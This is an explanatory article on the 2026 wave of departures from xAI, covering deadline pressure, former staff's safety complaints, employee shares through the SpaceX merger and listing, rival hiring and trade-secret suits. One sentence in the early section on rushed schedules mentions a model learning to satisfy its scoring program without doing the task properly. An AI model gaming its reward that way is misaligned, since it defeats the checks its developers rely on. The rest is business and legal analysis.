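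In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that managers should set such deadlines only if they are really willing to miss them. He argued that staff who fear for their jobs will treat a target as fixed and save time wherever they can.

At any laboratory, a fixed deadline can make a language model worse, for example because the team does fewer small trial runs before the large one. Suppose that the part of the prediction penalty that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^(−b), where C is the compute used and b is about 0.05, and that the team estimates b for each design from its small runs. If the large run uses 1,000 times as much compute, an error of only 0.01 in b changes the predicted penalty by a factor of 1,000^0.01, or about 7%. That is roughly the gain from quadrupling the compute, since 4^0.05 is also about 1.07. A team that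 skips trials to save a week could therefore choose a design that performs as if it had been trained on a cluster a quarter of the size.

Hurried data cleaning does damage that is harder to see. Duplicates waste compute, and low-quality data makes the model's output worse. If test questions stay in the training data, the model may also score well because it was trained on them, leading the team to overestimate the model's abilities.

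Delays tend to shorten the last stages of a project. A 100-day schedule might allow 20 days for data and trials, 50 for pretraining, 20 for post-training and 10 for evaluation. If a fault delays pretraining by 10 days, the team can hardly speed up the rest of the run, because the number of chips limits its pace. That leaves 20 days instead of 30 for post-training and evaluation. The model then gets less practice in reinforcement learning, and engineers have less time to notice if it has learned to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task properly.

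Cutting the evaluation short leaves the team less sure how often the chatbot will give dangerous replies. If testers try *n* typical prompts and see no dangerous replies, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is 1% with 300 prompts and 0.01% with 30,000. For a chatbot that gives a million replies a day, these limits correspond to 10,000 and 100 dangerous replies a day.

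This reasoning is general, and little public evidence shows which of these shortcuts, if any, xAI took. The closest evidence is a Financial Times report, relayed by Tangermann, that staff worried poor training data had put Grok behind its rivals in coding. Rushed preparation could have caused that, but so could a shortage of good coding data, which is harder to collect for a company with fewer programmers among its customers.

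### Complaints about safety and the product

The strongest criticism comes from two former employees quoted anonymously in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, by Hayden Field of The Verge. One, who had left earlier in 2026 and feared retaliation, said many people at the company were disillusioned by its focus on sexual content and its disregard for safety. This source called safety "a dead org at xAI". The other said that engineers sent changes straight to the live product, for a long time without any human review, and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship.

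Both sources could have seen how xAI released its models, but neither could observe Musk's motives directly. They also disagreed about how bad things were. The second said there was "zero safety whatsoever", while the first said that basic filters remained, such as those against child sexual abuse material. xAI did have a safety team, and Norman Mu, who led it, wrote in a farewell post that the team had produced the company's first risk management framework and first model cards, which are public summaries of how a model behaves in tests.

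Still, press coverage supports part of the complaint. Fortune (2025) reported in July that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety test results, which most leading laboratories publish in some form. The company did not answer the magazine's questions. xAI may have run unpublished tests, but outsiders could not judge them.

Mowshowitz posted the quotations from The Verge on X, and Musk replied that xAI had no safety team "because everyone's job is safety". He wrote that such a team would be a powerless "fake department" meant to reassure outsiders. He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either, yet made the safest car and the safest rocket.

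This is partly reasonable, because the engineers who build a system often understand its faults best and may ignore a separate department that cannot stop a release. But Mowshowitz pointed out that Tesla has a health and safety team, and that SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. Musk also did not answer the claim about unreviewed changes. Engineers who must both meet a deadline and decide whether the product is safe have a conflict of interest, and a separate team with the power to delay a release would reduce it.

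Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court on 9 June, alleging wrongful dismissal after repeated warnings about Grok's safety. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that the co-founder Jimmy Ba flouted those instructions. Ba allegedly fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to brief the company's leaders on AI safety.

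Kim is a named source and made the claims in court, where the company can contest them. They are still allegations by someone seeking damages, and Kim filed them three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment. Kim was dismissed five months before the merger, so the dismissal is evidence about conditions at xAI but does not count toward the 50 departures.

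Kim's picture of Musk is at least consistent with some of what Musk has said. According to Contrary Research, he argued with Google's Larry Page in 2013 that AI without safeguards might make humans extinct. In July 2026, Musk proposed that leading AI companies review one another's most advanced models before release and hold a call every few weeks about safety and security (Fortune (2026)). That proposal is in tension with the reply about xAI, since it implies that people outside the team that built a model should check it.

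Former staff were also unhappy with the product. One of The Verge's sources said xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and had never made a leap beyond what OpenAI or Anthropic had released, "although we were iterating really fast" (Futurism). If that is right, a lack of speed was not the main problem, and Musk's push to go faster would not have helped. Gizmodo, summarising a New York Times investigation of xAI, described a company more interested in social media attention and new users than in its stated mission of seeking truth.

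### What people said as they left

The public farewells were mostly warm. Nolan reported that Ba thanked Musk and promised to "continue to stay close as a friend of the team". Guodong Zhang, whom Musk had reportedly just stripped of the job's main duties, wrote of a "wild journey" and excitement about what came next (Futurism). Tony Wu said it was time for a new chapter.

A few posts were more critical. Vahid Kazemi, who quit just before the merger, wrote that all AI laboratories were "building the exact same thing, and it's boring". Another former employee, who was starting a company called Nuraline with ex-colleagues, wrote of seeing "raw intelligence" get "lobotomized by the finest human errors", but did not say whose errors they were.

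Farewell posts are a poor guide to why people leave. Departing employees may need references or investors, some still own shares in the company, and those who post on X are using a site their former employer owns. People who have just lost their jobs are also less likely to write a farewell post.

Current staff also have reason to be careful about speaking publicly. Wayt and Holmes's *How xAI Plans to Automate White-Collar Workers* mentions an engineer who left xAI shortly after the release of a podcast in which he or she had discussed the company's work. The timing does not prove that the podcast caused the departure, but colleagues could easily have concluded that it did.

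Anonymous accounts have the opposite bias, because people with a grievance have more reason to talk to a reporter. Suppose 10 of 50 people left over safety and 40 for other reasons. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second talk to reporters, the reporters hear from five people who left over safety and four who did not. Safety would then look like the main reason for leaving, although only one in five left because of it. The real proportions are unknown. Anonymous sources can show that a problem existed, especially when they describe something they saw, but not how many people left because of it.

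### The case for intense work

People who joined xAI in its later years had reason to expect long hours. *xAI founding member describes 'grind' to get first Grok model out* (2026), a Business Insider article, mentions 36-hour shifts, bets on speed with a Cybertruck as the prize, and the many jokes online about employees sleeping in tents at the office. The company's job advertisements used milder language. One for a *Systems Engineering Tutor*, a specialist who helps train the models, promised a "fast-paced environment" and a flat structure in which everyone does hands-on work.

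Some staff appeared to enjoy working at xAI. In March 2026, while colleagues were leaving, the software engineer Giri Kuncoro posted at 5:30 a.m. about finishing a 19-hour day and wrote, "I've never felt more alive" (Business Today (2026)). Storyboard18's *Inside xAI* quoted another engineer, Jiang, who said in September 2025 that it was humbling to work with "the most talented people on the planet". Both were publicly praising their current employer, so their enthusiasm needs the same caution as a farewell post.

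Co-founder Toby Pohlen's defence carries more weight because Pohlen had already left. Pohlen recalled that at 1:30 a.m. on 3 November 2023, Musk texted the team that the next 36 hours would have to be "extremely hardcore". At that point xAI had only a "somewhat fine-tuned base model and a half-baked UI". By the following evening it had announced Grok. The sprint gave an unknown company a product that people talked about, although a day and a half leaves little time for post-training or evaluation.

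Defenders can also point to the data centres, since xAI had the first cluster at Colossus running in 122 days. But construction has a clear end point, and managers can often speed it up by adding crews and running shifts around the clock. Research is less predictable. A tired researcher may misread an experiment and send an expensive training run in the wrong direction, and xAI could not replace its experts as easily as a construction crew.

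Pohlen did not defend long hours for their own sake either. On leaving in February, Pohlen listed sleeping more than eight hours as the top priority. In the later post, Pohlen warned against working late to be seen and told readers not to "confuse pain with progress". Pohlen argued that hard work pays off when both the goal and the means of reaching it are "crystal clear". xAI met that condition in November 2023, when a small team had one product to launch, but probably not in early 2026, when the company reorganised twice and Pohlen's project, Macrohard, stalled.

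## Employee shares and the SpaceX stock market listing

Staff who disliked the hours had a financial reason to stay. 字母榜 noted from public salary data that xAI engineers received part of their pay in shares. Anyone who resigned too early lost some of those shares. The merger and the stock market listing changed what the shares were worth and when staff could sell them, which changed the financial cost of leaving.

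### Vesting, tender offers and lock-ups

Technology companies usually award shares that vest in stages over several years. An employee who leaves keeps the vested shares and normally loses the rest.

SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended draft of its prospectus from early June 2026, describes several vesting schedules. Under one, a quarter of the award vests after a year and the rest in quarterly instalments until the end of the fourth year. Under another, the first eighth vests after six months. Someone who joined in November 2025 and resigned in late May 2026 would have left with an eighth of the award under the second schedule and nothing under the first.

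Employee stock awards come in different forms. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share when the unit vests. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. Restricted shares belong to the employee from the start, but the company can take back any that have not vested.

Vested shares in a private company are still hard to sell because they have no public market. Many companies therefore arrange tender offers, in which employees may sell some vested shares to the company or to chosen investors. SpaceX regularly bought shares this way. In 2025 it paid current and former employees $522 million for 14 million shares, which they had to have held for more than six months. Musk's trust bought another $1.4 billion of shares from current and former employees that year. SpaceX listed only one xAI repurchase for 2025, worth $600 million and from a single shareholder,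 so xAI's staff had probably had fewer chances to sell.

When a company lists on the stock market, existing shareholders usually agree not to sell their shares during a lock-up period, typically 180 days. Fortune (2026) explained that this reassures new investors that the people who know the company best are keeping their shares. When the lock-up ends, many holders sell at once and the price often falls.

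### From xAI shares to SpaceX shares

On the day of the merger, Wang (2026) reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says* that each xAI share would become 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. SpaceX later confirmed the ratio in its prospectus. At that ratio, an employee with 10,000 vested xAI shares received 1,433 SpaceX shares.

SpaceX gave every "eligible service provider" who held xAI common stock, and people with vested options or vested stock units, the choice of taking $75.46 in cash for each xAI share. Outside investors had paid the same price in xAI's latest funding round. The offer was wider than Wang's source described, who said that "some xAI executives" could take the cash.

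A holder who took cash for 10,000 xAI shares received $754,600 before tax. Dividing the cash price of $75.46 per share by the exchange ratio of 0.1433 implies a price of $526.59 per SpaceX share, consistent with the roughly $527 reported in Outlook Business' *SpaceX Acquires xAI as Elon Musk Aims to Build Space-Based AI Data*. At that price the cash and the shares were worth the same, so the choice depended on what people expected SpaceX to be worth later and how much risk they wanted to take.

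Many employees took at least some cash. SpaceX reported that, as part of the merger, it bought 25.4 million shares (adjusted for a later split) from current and former xAI employees for $2.4 billion. About 20 million of the shares it retired this way were Class B, which carry ten votes each. Companies often reserve such shares for founders and early staff, so much of the money may have gone to a small number of people.

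In the merger, each unvested xAI stock unit became 0.1433 of an unvested SpaceX unit, and the employee still had to work until the original vesting date. Options also kept their terms, with the number of shares and the purchase price adjusted. For example, the right to buy 10,000 xAI shares at $10 each became the right to buy 1,433 SpaceX shares at $69.78 each, so the total cost remained about $100,000.

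On 4 May 2026, SpaceX split each share into five. The 1,433 shares became 7,165, and the implied merger price fell from $526.59 to $105.32. The split did not change the total value of a holding, but comparing a price from before it with one from after it makes the shares seem to have lost most of their value.

### The listing and what the shares were worth

According to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), the company sold 555,555,555 new shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion. Trading began on Nasdaq on 12 June. The banks running the sale also had an option to buy another 83 million shares. SpaceX announced at the closing that they had used it in full, which brought the total to about $86 billion.

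The shares closed at $160.95 on the first day, after passing $176 during trading. 字母榜 reported that more than 4,400 current and former SpaceX employees were now millionaires on paper, and that about 400 held shares worth over $100 million. These figures cover the whole company, including people who had built rockets there for 20 years, so they are of little use for estimating what a typical Grok engineer held.

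The table follows the 10,000 xAI shares, first for an employee whose shares had all vested and then for one with half of them unvested. It excludes tax and assumes that nobody took the cash or sold any shares.

| Date and price | Price per SpaceX share after the split | All 10,000 vested | Half vested: kept on leaving | Half unvested: lost on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February, merger | $105.32 | $755,000 | $377,000 | $377,000 |
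| 11 June, offer price | $135.00 | $967,000 | $484,000 | $484,000 |
| 12 June, first close | $160.95 | $1,153,000 | $577,000 | $577,000 |

The full holding gains or loses $71,650 in value with every $10 change in the share price. It would be worth less than the cash offered in February only if the price fell below $105.32.

An employee whose shares had all vested lost none by resigning. Such an employee would have had 7,165 shares on 12 June whether they left on 3 February or stayed until the listing, as long as they had sold none. The listing made a difference only to people with unvested shares, because it raised the value of what they would give up by leaving from $377,000 to $484,000, or by 28%.

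Even that figure exaggerates what people lost by leaving before the listing. Suppose the 5,000 unvested xAI shares were due to vest in eight equal quarterly instalments over the next two years. Each instalment would be about 448 SpaceX shares, worth about $60,000 at the offer price. The listing came 130 days after the merger, enough time for one or two instalments. Staying until June would have earned this employee $60,000 to $121,000 in shares. The rest of the $484,000 would have been pay for work after that.

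A rival can recruit an employee by offering new shares to replace the ones they would lose, but this becomes expensive when the old shares have risen in value. At the end of 2025, employees across the combined company held 109 million restricted stock units, worth an average of $40.49 each when granted. At $135, each was worth more than three times as much, so a competitor that matched only the original value would have replaced less than a third of what the recruit gave up.

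New employees gained less from the rise, since a company normally bases the size of a new award on the current share price. SpaceX could also reserve up to 5% of the shares in the listing for selected employees and other people chosen by its executives. These buyers paid the offer price and faced no lock-up, so any who sold at the first day's close made 19%. The number of Grok engineers who took part is not public.

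### When staff could sell

Most employees' shares were subject to a 180-day lock-up with staged releases. Musk agreed to keep all of his for 366 days, and some large shareholders accepted restrictions that last into the summer of 2027.

Several technology companies, including Airbnb and Reddit, had already shortened or staggered their lock-ups to avoid a rush of selling on a single day. Ali Perry, a lawyer at Mayer Brown who specialises in listings, told BNN Bloomberg (2026) that it was "probably better for the market" not to have "one big lock-up cliff".

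SpaceX published its first results as a public company on 4 August. Holders could sell from the second trading day afterwards, as Morningstar's *Why SpaceX’s earnings will likely be followed by a wave of stock* had explained. The later dates below follow from the percentages and day counts in the prospectus. The last column applies the percentages to the 7,165 vested shares in the example.

| Date in 2026 | Newly released | Total released | Shares the employee could have sold by then |
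|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | 20% | 20% | 1,433 |
| 20 August | 7% | 27% | 1,935 |
| 9 September | 7% | 34% | 2,436 |
| 24 September | 7% | 41% | 2,938 |
| 9 October | 7% | 48% | 3,439 |
| 22 October | 28% | 76% | 5,445 |
| 24 October | 7% | 83% | 5,947 |
| 8 December | 17% | 100% | 7,165 |

SpaceX had promised to release another 10% in August if the shares closed at $175.50 or more, 30% above the offer price, on at least five of the ten trading days up to the results. But Webull's *Elon Musk Can't Sell SpaceX Stock Until June 2027* put the number released on 6 August at just under 912 million. That matches the basic 20% alone, so the condition evidently wasn't met. The example holding was therefore worth less than about $1,257,000 on at least six of those ten days.

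The lock-up applied equally to shares held by current and former employees. On 6 August, an engineer who had resigned in February could sell the same proportion of their old shares as one who had stayed. Employees who stayed continued to vest shares but could not start selling any earlier.

Among the exceptions, employees could sell enough shares to cover the tax due when an award vested, and SpaceX could buy shares back through a tender offer approved by its board. Neither of these allowed most people to sell a large holding freely before August.

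### Did people leave to cash out?

The merger and the listing may explain the departures by having made people rich enough to leave. However, the listing cannot explain any of the departures in The Information's count, because everyone counted had left by mid-May, about a month before trading began and almost three months before the first lock-up release.

The cash offered at the merger is a more plausible explanation for the departures because it was available at the right time, but nobody had to resign to take it. Current employees could sell vested shares for $75.46 each and keep their jobs while their remaining shares vested. Former employees also qualified.

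The merger did not speed up vesting for staff either. Some takeovers do, and employees can leave with shares they would otherwise have waited years for. xAI did have a similar arrangement for warrants it had issued to customers, all of which became fully vested SpaceX shares.

Cash can still make people more willing to leave. Someone who had endured exhausting work mainly in hope of a payout no longer needed to wait for one, and a person with a few million dollars can afford to take a break or start a company.

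This fits the exits in the second week of February best. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced theirs seven and eight days after the merger, and Nolan reported that several other technical staff did the same that week. But Musk also reorganised the company at that time, so it is unclear from the dates whether people left because of the money, the reorganisation or both. It is also not public whether Wu or Ba took any cash.

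The explanation is weaker for the departures in late February and March. Toby Pohlen left a project that soon stalled, and Guodong Zhang announced a departure after reportedly losing the main duties of the job. Both had more immediate reasons to leave than a payment they could have collected weeks earlier.

The timing of the April and May departures is harder to interpret. Nolan had reported in February that Musk was aiming for a listing as early as June, so these people knew that a public market was probably close. They kept their vested shares when they left, and staying would not have let them sell those shares any sooner, but they gave up the instalments that had not yet vested. Some may have timed their exits to follow a vesting date, though outsiders can't check this without knowing when each person's award began.

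Departures before 2 February, such as those of Greg Yang and Vahid Kazemi, came too early for the merger payment to be the obvious cause. Yang and Kazemi may have expected a deal, but there is no evidence that they did, and Yang left for health reasons.

Some people also seem willing to leave despite having a great deal to lose. SpaceX's accounts list 42 million restricted shares as cancelled in 2025, which normally happens when a holder leaves before the shares vest. At the merger price, they would have been worth $4.4 billion. The awards were worth almost nothing when granted, so they probably dated from xAI's founding, and two of its co-founders left in 2025. SpaceX did not name the holders, and some of the cancellations may have had other causes.

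Another 34 million restricted shares, worth $3.6 billion at the merger price, had not vested by the end of the year. If the seven co-founders who left after the merger held many of them, they probably gave up far more than any researcher in the worked example. People who mainly wanted money would have had a strong reason to stay until those shares vested.

Money probably made it easier for some people to leave in February, but it does not explain most of the exits. The case that people left to cash out would be stronger if SpaceX had published figures showing that many of them sold their shares, or if departures had clustered just after vesting dates.

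### Research on departures after a listing

The evidence that researchers leave after a company lists is stronger than the evidence that they leave before. The best-known study, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) by the economist Shai Bernstein, compares US companies that applied to list and went ahead with companies that applied and then withdrew. A simple comparison of public and private companies would be misleading, since a company may choose to list just when its research is at its best.

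Those two groups could still differ, because weak companies may be more likely to withdraw. To address this, Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each application. A falling market makes companies more likely to withdraw for reasons that have little to do with their own research, so market movements work somewhat like a lottery that decides which similar companies go public.

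Bernstein measured the quality of a company's research by how often later patents cited its patents. After listing, companies produced about as many patents as before, but the patents' average quality fell by about 40% compared with companies that stayed private. Skilled inventors became more likely to leave, and the work of those who stayed became less influential. Listed companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

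The result cannot explain the 50 departures that The Information reported, because they happened before the listing, but it suggests that SpaceXAI's risk of losing researchers did not end in June. However, most of the companies Bernstein studied were far smaller than SpaceX, and patents are a poor measure of work on language models because companies keep much of it secret or publish it as papers.

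Staff have had a real chance to sell only since August, and by late October they could have sold 83% of the shares they held at the listing. No wave of resignations has come to light since then. The largest known reduction in that period, around 60 people from Grok Imagine, was a layoff, so it is not evidence of whether employees who had sold shares chose to leave. Those who remain also have unvested shares to wait for, in many cases until 2028 or later.

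## Where the departing staff went

By mid-May 2026, Meta had hired at least 11 of xAI's former researchers and engineers since February, and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, had hired at least seven. Ashraf cites The Information for both figures. Anthropic had hired at least two people from xAI since the start of the year.

The 18 are at most 36% of the more than 50 people who left, or 40% with Anthropic's two. The destinations of at least 30 people are therefore unreported. Some joined other laboratories or started companies. Others may have been resting or looking for work, especially those the company had laid off or fired. Meta and Thinking Machines may also have hired people The Information's sources did not know about, and a few of the known hires may have left xAI before the merger.

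The figures don't include names, so outsiders cannot tell which Grok teams lost people to which company. Most of the moves described publicly in detail involve people who left in 2025.

### Meta's offer

Meta has spent heavily on recruiting for its Superintelligence Labs, which Alexandr Wang leads. Its pay packages reach seven figures with "no strings attached", according to TechCrunch's *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain*. Ashraf described the packages for former xAI staff as substantial, but no individual offer is public.

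Even $1 million, the bottom of that range, is more than twice what the engineer in the earlier example would have lost by leaving, which was $377,000 in unvested shares valued at the merger price. Meta's shares are also already publicly traded, so employees can normally sell them soon after they vest, without waiting for a lock-up to end.

Computing resources were probably also part of the attraction. Meta plans to spend over $600 billion in the United States over three years on developing superintelligence, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). That averages $200 billion a year, ten times xAI's last funding round. Researchers with more chips can run more experiments and wait less for the results. Meta needed people who could keep a training run going across a very large cluster. Few engineers have done that, but some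 of xAI's had, with about 100,000 chips.

### Thinking Machines Lab's offer

Thinking Machines had about 140 employees when TechCrunch described its recruiting, and investors valued it at $12 billion. The seven hires from xAI were equal to about 5% of its staff, so they mattered far more to Thinking Machines than the 11 did to Meta. A new employee there could also expect more say over what the company built. Thinking Machines was also recruiting from Meta, Apple and Microsoft.

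A start-up like this usually cannot match Meta's cash pay. Fortune (2026) reported in January that young laboratories could give their founding teams equity that might one day be worth billions, but could not afford high-six- and seven-figure cash packages for many employees. Recruits may also see a start-up's stock options as riskier than shares in a listed company or options in an established laboratory.

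A made-up example shows how optimistic an engineer would have to be to choose the start-up over Meta. Suppose Thinking Machines grants options over 0.05% of the company, priced at the $12 billion valuation, and later funding rounds shrink the stake by a fifth. The options would cost $6 million to exercise. If the company reached $50 billion, the shares would be worth $20 million, for a gain of $14 million. At $15 billion or below, the options would be worth nothing. If Meta pays $1 million a year more, the engineer earns an extra $4 million there over four years. An engineer who cared only about the average payout, and thought the company would either reach $50 billion or fail to pass $15 billion, would choose the start-up only if the chance of reaching $50 billion seemed higher than about 29% (4 divided by 14).

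Some of the people Thinking Machines hired from xAI may have replaced Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, who left for OpenAI in January.

Thinking Machines continued to lose staff after The Information's count. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, stepped down in late July because of stress and illness and rejoined OpenAI within days, according to Constantin's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026). Weng went there to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to help build better ones. Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, by the count in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

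In August, Metz moved again, from OpenAI to Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to a source familiar with the matter cited in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Metz had worked for three rival laboratories in about eight months. In July, Google had lost two better-known researchers, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Axios listed Meta among the companies struggling to keep researchers despite its spending.

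Nearly every laboratory was losing staff, not only SpaceXAI. But rival offers explain where people went better than why they left. Someone who loses a job in a reorganisation needs a new employer whatever the market is like, and the market may mainly have made resigning less risky for everyone else.

### Companies founded by former xAI staff

The best-funded company to come out of xAI is River AI, based in Palo Alto. Its founder, Igor Babuschkin, helped start xAI and left in August 2025 to set up a venture capital firm. He incorporated River in Nevada on 20 April 2026, and it raised $1.1 billion within four months. Axios (2026) reported that General Catalyst and AMP PBC led the round, and that the chipmaker Nvidia and the investment arm of its rival AMD also took part.

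Babuschkin left too early to be in The Information's count, but some of River's first employees could be in it. Verdict reports that the founding team includes other people from xAI and Tesla, and the company began during the period the count covers. Their number and leaving dates are not public.

River sells tools for adapting open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for others to use. The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own* describes a service that handles fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so customers do not need their own infrastructure teams. Customers pay by the token and avoid renting chips that sit idle. River argues that companies should own their models instead of renting general-purpose ones from a large laboratory. Its business differs from Grok's but requires much of the same expertise in post-training.

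The service uses a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which makes fine-tuning much cheaper. A language model consists largely of matrices, or grids of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a matrix *W*. LoRA keeps *W* fixed, trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If the short sides of *B* and *A* are 16 numbers long, the two together contain about 131,000, or 128 times fewer. A customer can train and store a separate *B* and *A* for each task while using the same base model for all of them.

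River says a complex reinforcement learning run takes 15 to 20 minutes through its service, and that customers pay a quarter to half of what closed alternatives cost. It also plans to build hardware for personal AI. River did not disclose a valuation, but The Next Web cited a Forbes report from May that Babuschkin, a founder of xAI, was seeking up to $1 billion at a valuation of as much as $5 billion and intended to invest up to $100 million of his own money. The round exceeded the $1 billion target.

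Much less is public about Nuraline, the start-up announced in one of the farewell posts.

### What the law allows

Many places let employers make staff promise not to join a competitor for some time after they leave, but California, where the people who train Grok work, does not enforce most such promises. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or their share in one. An ordinary Grok engineer could therefore resign and start at Meta within days.

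The same engineer could not take xAI's code along. To win a claim under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company must show that the information was a trade secret, that the company took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it by improper means.

Some states also accept a theory of "inevitable disclosure", under which a court can act because a person's new job is so similar to the old one that they cannot avoid using the former employer's secrets. California rejects it. The law firm Beck Reed Riden, in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, traces this to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), where the court reasoned that the theory would turn an ordinary employment contract into a ban on competing. In a later California case, the court held that possessing a trade secret without using it is not misappropriation.

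This matters for a laboratory because an engineer who remembers which small trials gave misleading results can hardly avoid using that knowledge in the next job. The law may still protect specific secrets that a person has memorised, but xAI could not stop someone from joining Thinking Machines just because that person was likely to remember such secrets.

### The suit against Xuechen Li

xAI has tried to enforce its rights against one former engineer, Xuechen Li, who joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and had access to its whole range of technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August 2025, makes four claims: breach of a confidentiality agreement, misappropriation of trade secrets, violation of California's computer access law, and fraud.

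xAI alleges that Li copied confidential files to a personal storage system on 25 July 2025, three days before resigning to join OpenAI (PPC Land). It also says that Li admitted the theft at meetings on 14 and 15 August and in a handwritten note. xAI further alleges that Li let it search some devices but had already changed the password to an important account (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*). Li says in court filings that the FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and that Li is under criminal investigation.

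On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*. It barred Li from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion of its confidential information. Trade secret law can keep someone out of a job even in California, but this ban was temporary and depended on evidence about particular files.

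Li invoked the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination in response to many of xAI's demands for information. Lin ruled that Li had to attend questioning but could refuse to answer individual questions. She set a hearing on a longer-lasting order for December 2025. It is unclear how that hearing ended or whether prosecutors have brought charges.

### The suit against OpenAI

In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to obtain trade secrets. Eight engineers and executives had moved to OpenAI in quick succession that summer. xAI alleged that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code, and that a finance executive had taken plans for expanding its data centres. It pointed out that several of the eight had dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

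OpenAI (2025) denied the allegation of improper recruiting in its formal answer. It said it had withdrawn Li's job offer before he started work, and that Fraiture had deleted the downloaded material before joining. OpenAI also argued that xAI had sued in bad faith. If a court agreed, OpenAI could recover its legal fees.

Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026, three weeks after the merger, but let xAI try again. She found that the complaint described what employees had done before they joined OpenAI, and gave too little reason to think that OpenAI had encouraged the copying or received the files. xAI's earlier success against Li weakened this case, because Li never worked at OpenAI and xAI therefore had little basis for arguing that OpenAI had used what Li allegedly took.

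xAI filed a new version in March, and Lin dismissed that too on 15 June. It relied on interview questions about Li's past projects, which she considered a routine part of hiring. Treating them as an attempt to obtain secrets would "potentially expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", she wrote in the ruling, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). This dismissal was with prejudice, meaning that xAI cannot file the claims again. Lin thought that continuing would be "futile", according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

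xAI appealed. Its opening brief, which MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) summarised on 24 August, argues that Lin set "an impossibly high bar" and gave bad actors a way to escape liability. That brief is the latest known step in the case.

The brief's argument has merit, because a company usually cannot see a rival's internal records without a court order, and a court will issue one only if the case survives an early motion to dismiss. But if it were easier to survive that motion, any laboratory that lost several people to a competitor could sue and gain access to some of the competitor's most sensitive records, and competitors might become reluctant to hire its staff.

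Even with that access, xAI would find it hard to prove that stolen code had shaped a finished model. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang*, a 2019 case about self-driving cars, the court accepted that a new company had probably used stolen code, partly because it demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide. Beck Reed Riden doubts that this reasoning would work as well in AI, where every large company keeps releasing models with new abilities, so a sudden improvement is not suspicious in itself.

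Lin's reasoning would also make it difficult for SpaceX to sue over the 2026 hires. SpaceX would need evidence that Meta or Thinking Machines had sought, received or used its secrets, not just that 11 people joined Meta and seven joined Thinking Machines within about three months.

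## The pretraining team after Juntang Zhuang left

Juntang Zhuang took over as the company's head of pretraining from the co-founder Manuel Kroiss, and both had left by mid-May 2026. The team had probably never been large, since only about 15 people worked on pretraining for Grok 3.

After the company lost two successive heads of pretraining, it was unclear whether it could still pretrain a strong model. If it could not, it would have to build Grok on another developer's model.

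### Zhuang's career

Zhuang's best-known research is about optimisers, the part of the training software that calculates how much to adjust each parameter after a batch of data. As a doctoral student at Yale, Zhuang was first author of *AdaBelief Optimizer* (2020), which modified a popular optimiser called Adam.

For each parameter, Adam computes a gradient *g*, which measures how the prediction penalty changes as the parameter changes, and keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients. It then moves the parameter by an amount proportional to *m* divided by the square root of the running average of *g*². AdaBelief replaces *g*² with (*g* − *m*)², so it takes longer steps when the gradient is steady and shorter ones when it varies. If the gradient has been 0.1 for many batches in a row, Adam divides 0.1 by 0.1 and takes a standard step, while AdaBelief divides 0.1 by a number close to zero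 and takes a much longer one.

Zhuang also worked on training methods with researchers at Google, then joined OpenAI, and is credited on both GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3. When Zhuang left, xAI lost someone who understood why training runs go wrong and had seen a rival laboratory build very large models. xAI did not depend on Zhuang's AdaBelief, since most large laboratories kept using Adam and its close relatives.

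### What a pretraining team does

The work starts with data. The team usually decides how much of each kind to use by training small models on different mixtures and comparing them. More code may make a model better at programming but worse at something else.

Data quality had held Grok back before the exits. Coinlive reported that Musk thought V8, the base model behind the public version of Grok at the time, was limited by the quality of its training data, and that its successor, V9, used better-cleaned data. After an engineer leaves, the company still has the cleaning programs and the final data mixture, but it may not have a record of the mixtures that failed or of why someone excluded a source that looks useful.

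The team then uses small models to predict how a large one will perform. The basic method is public. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their results to the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

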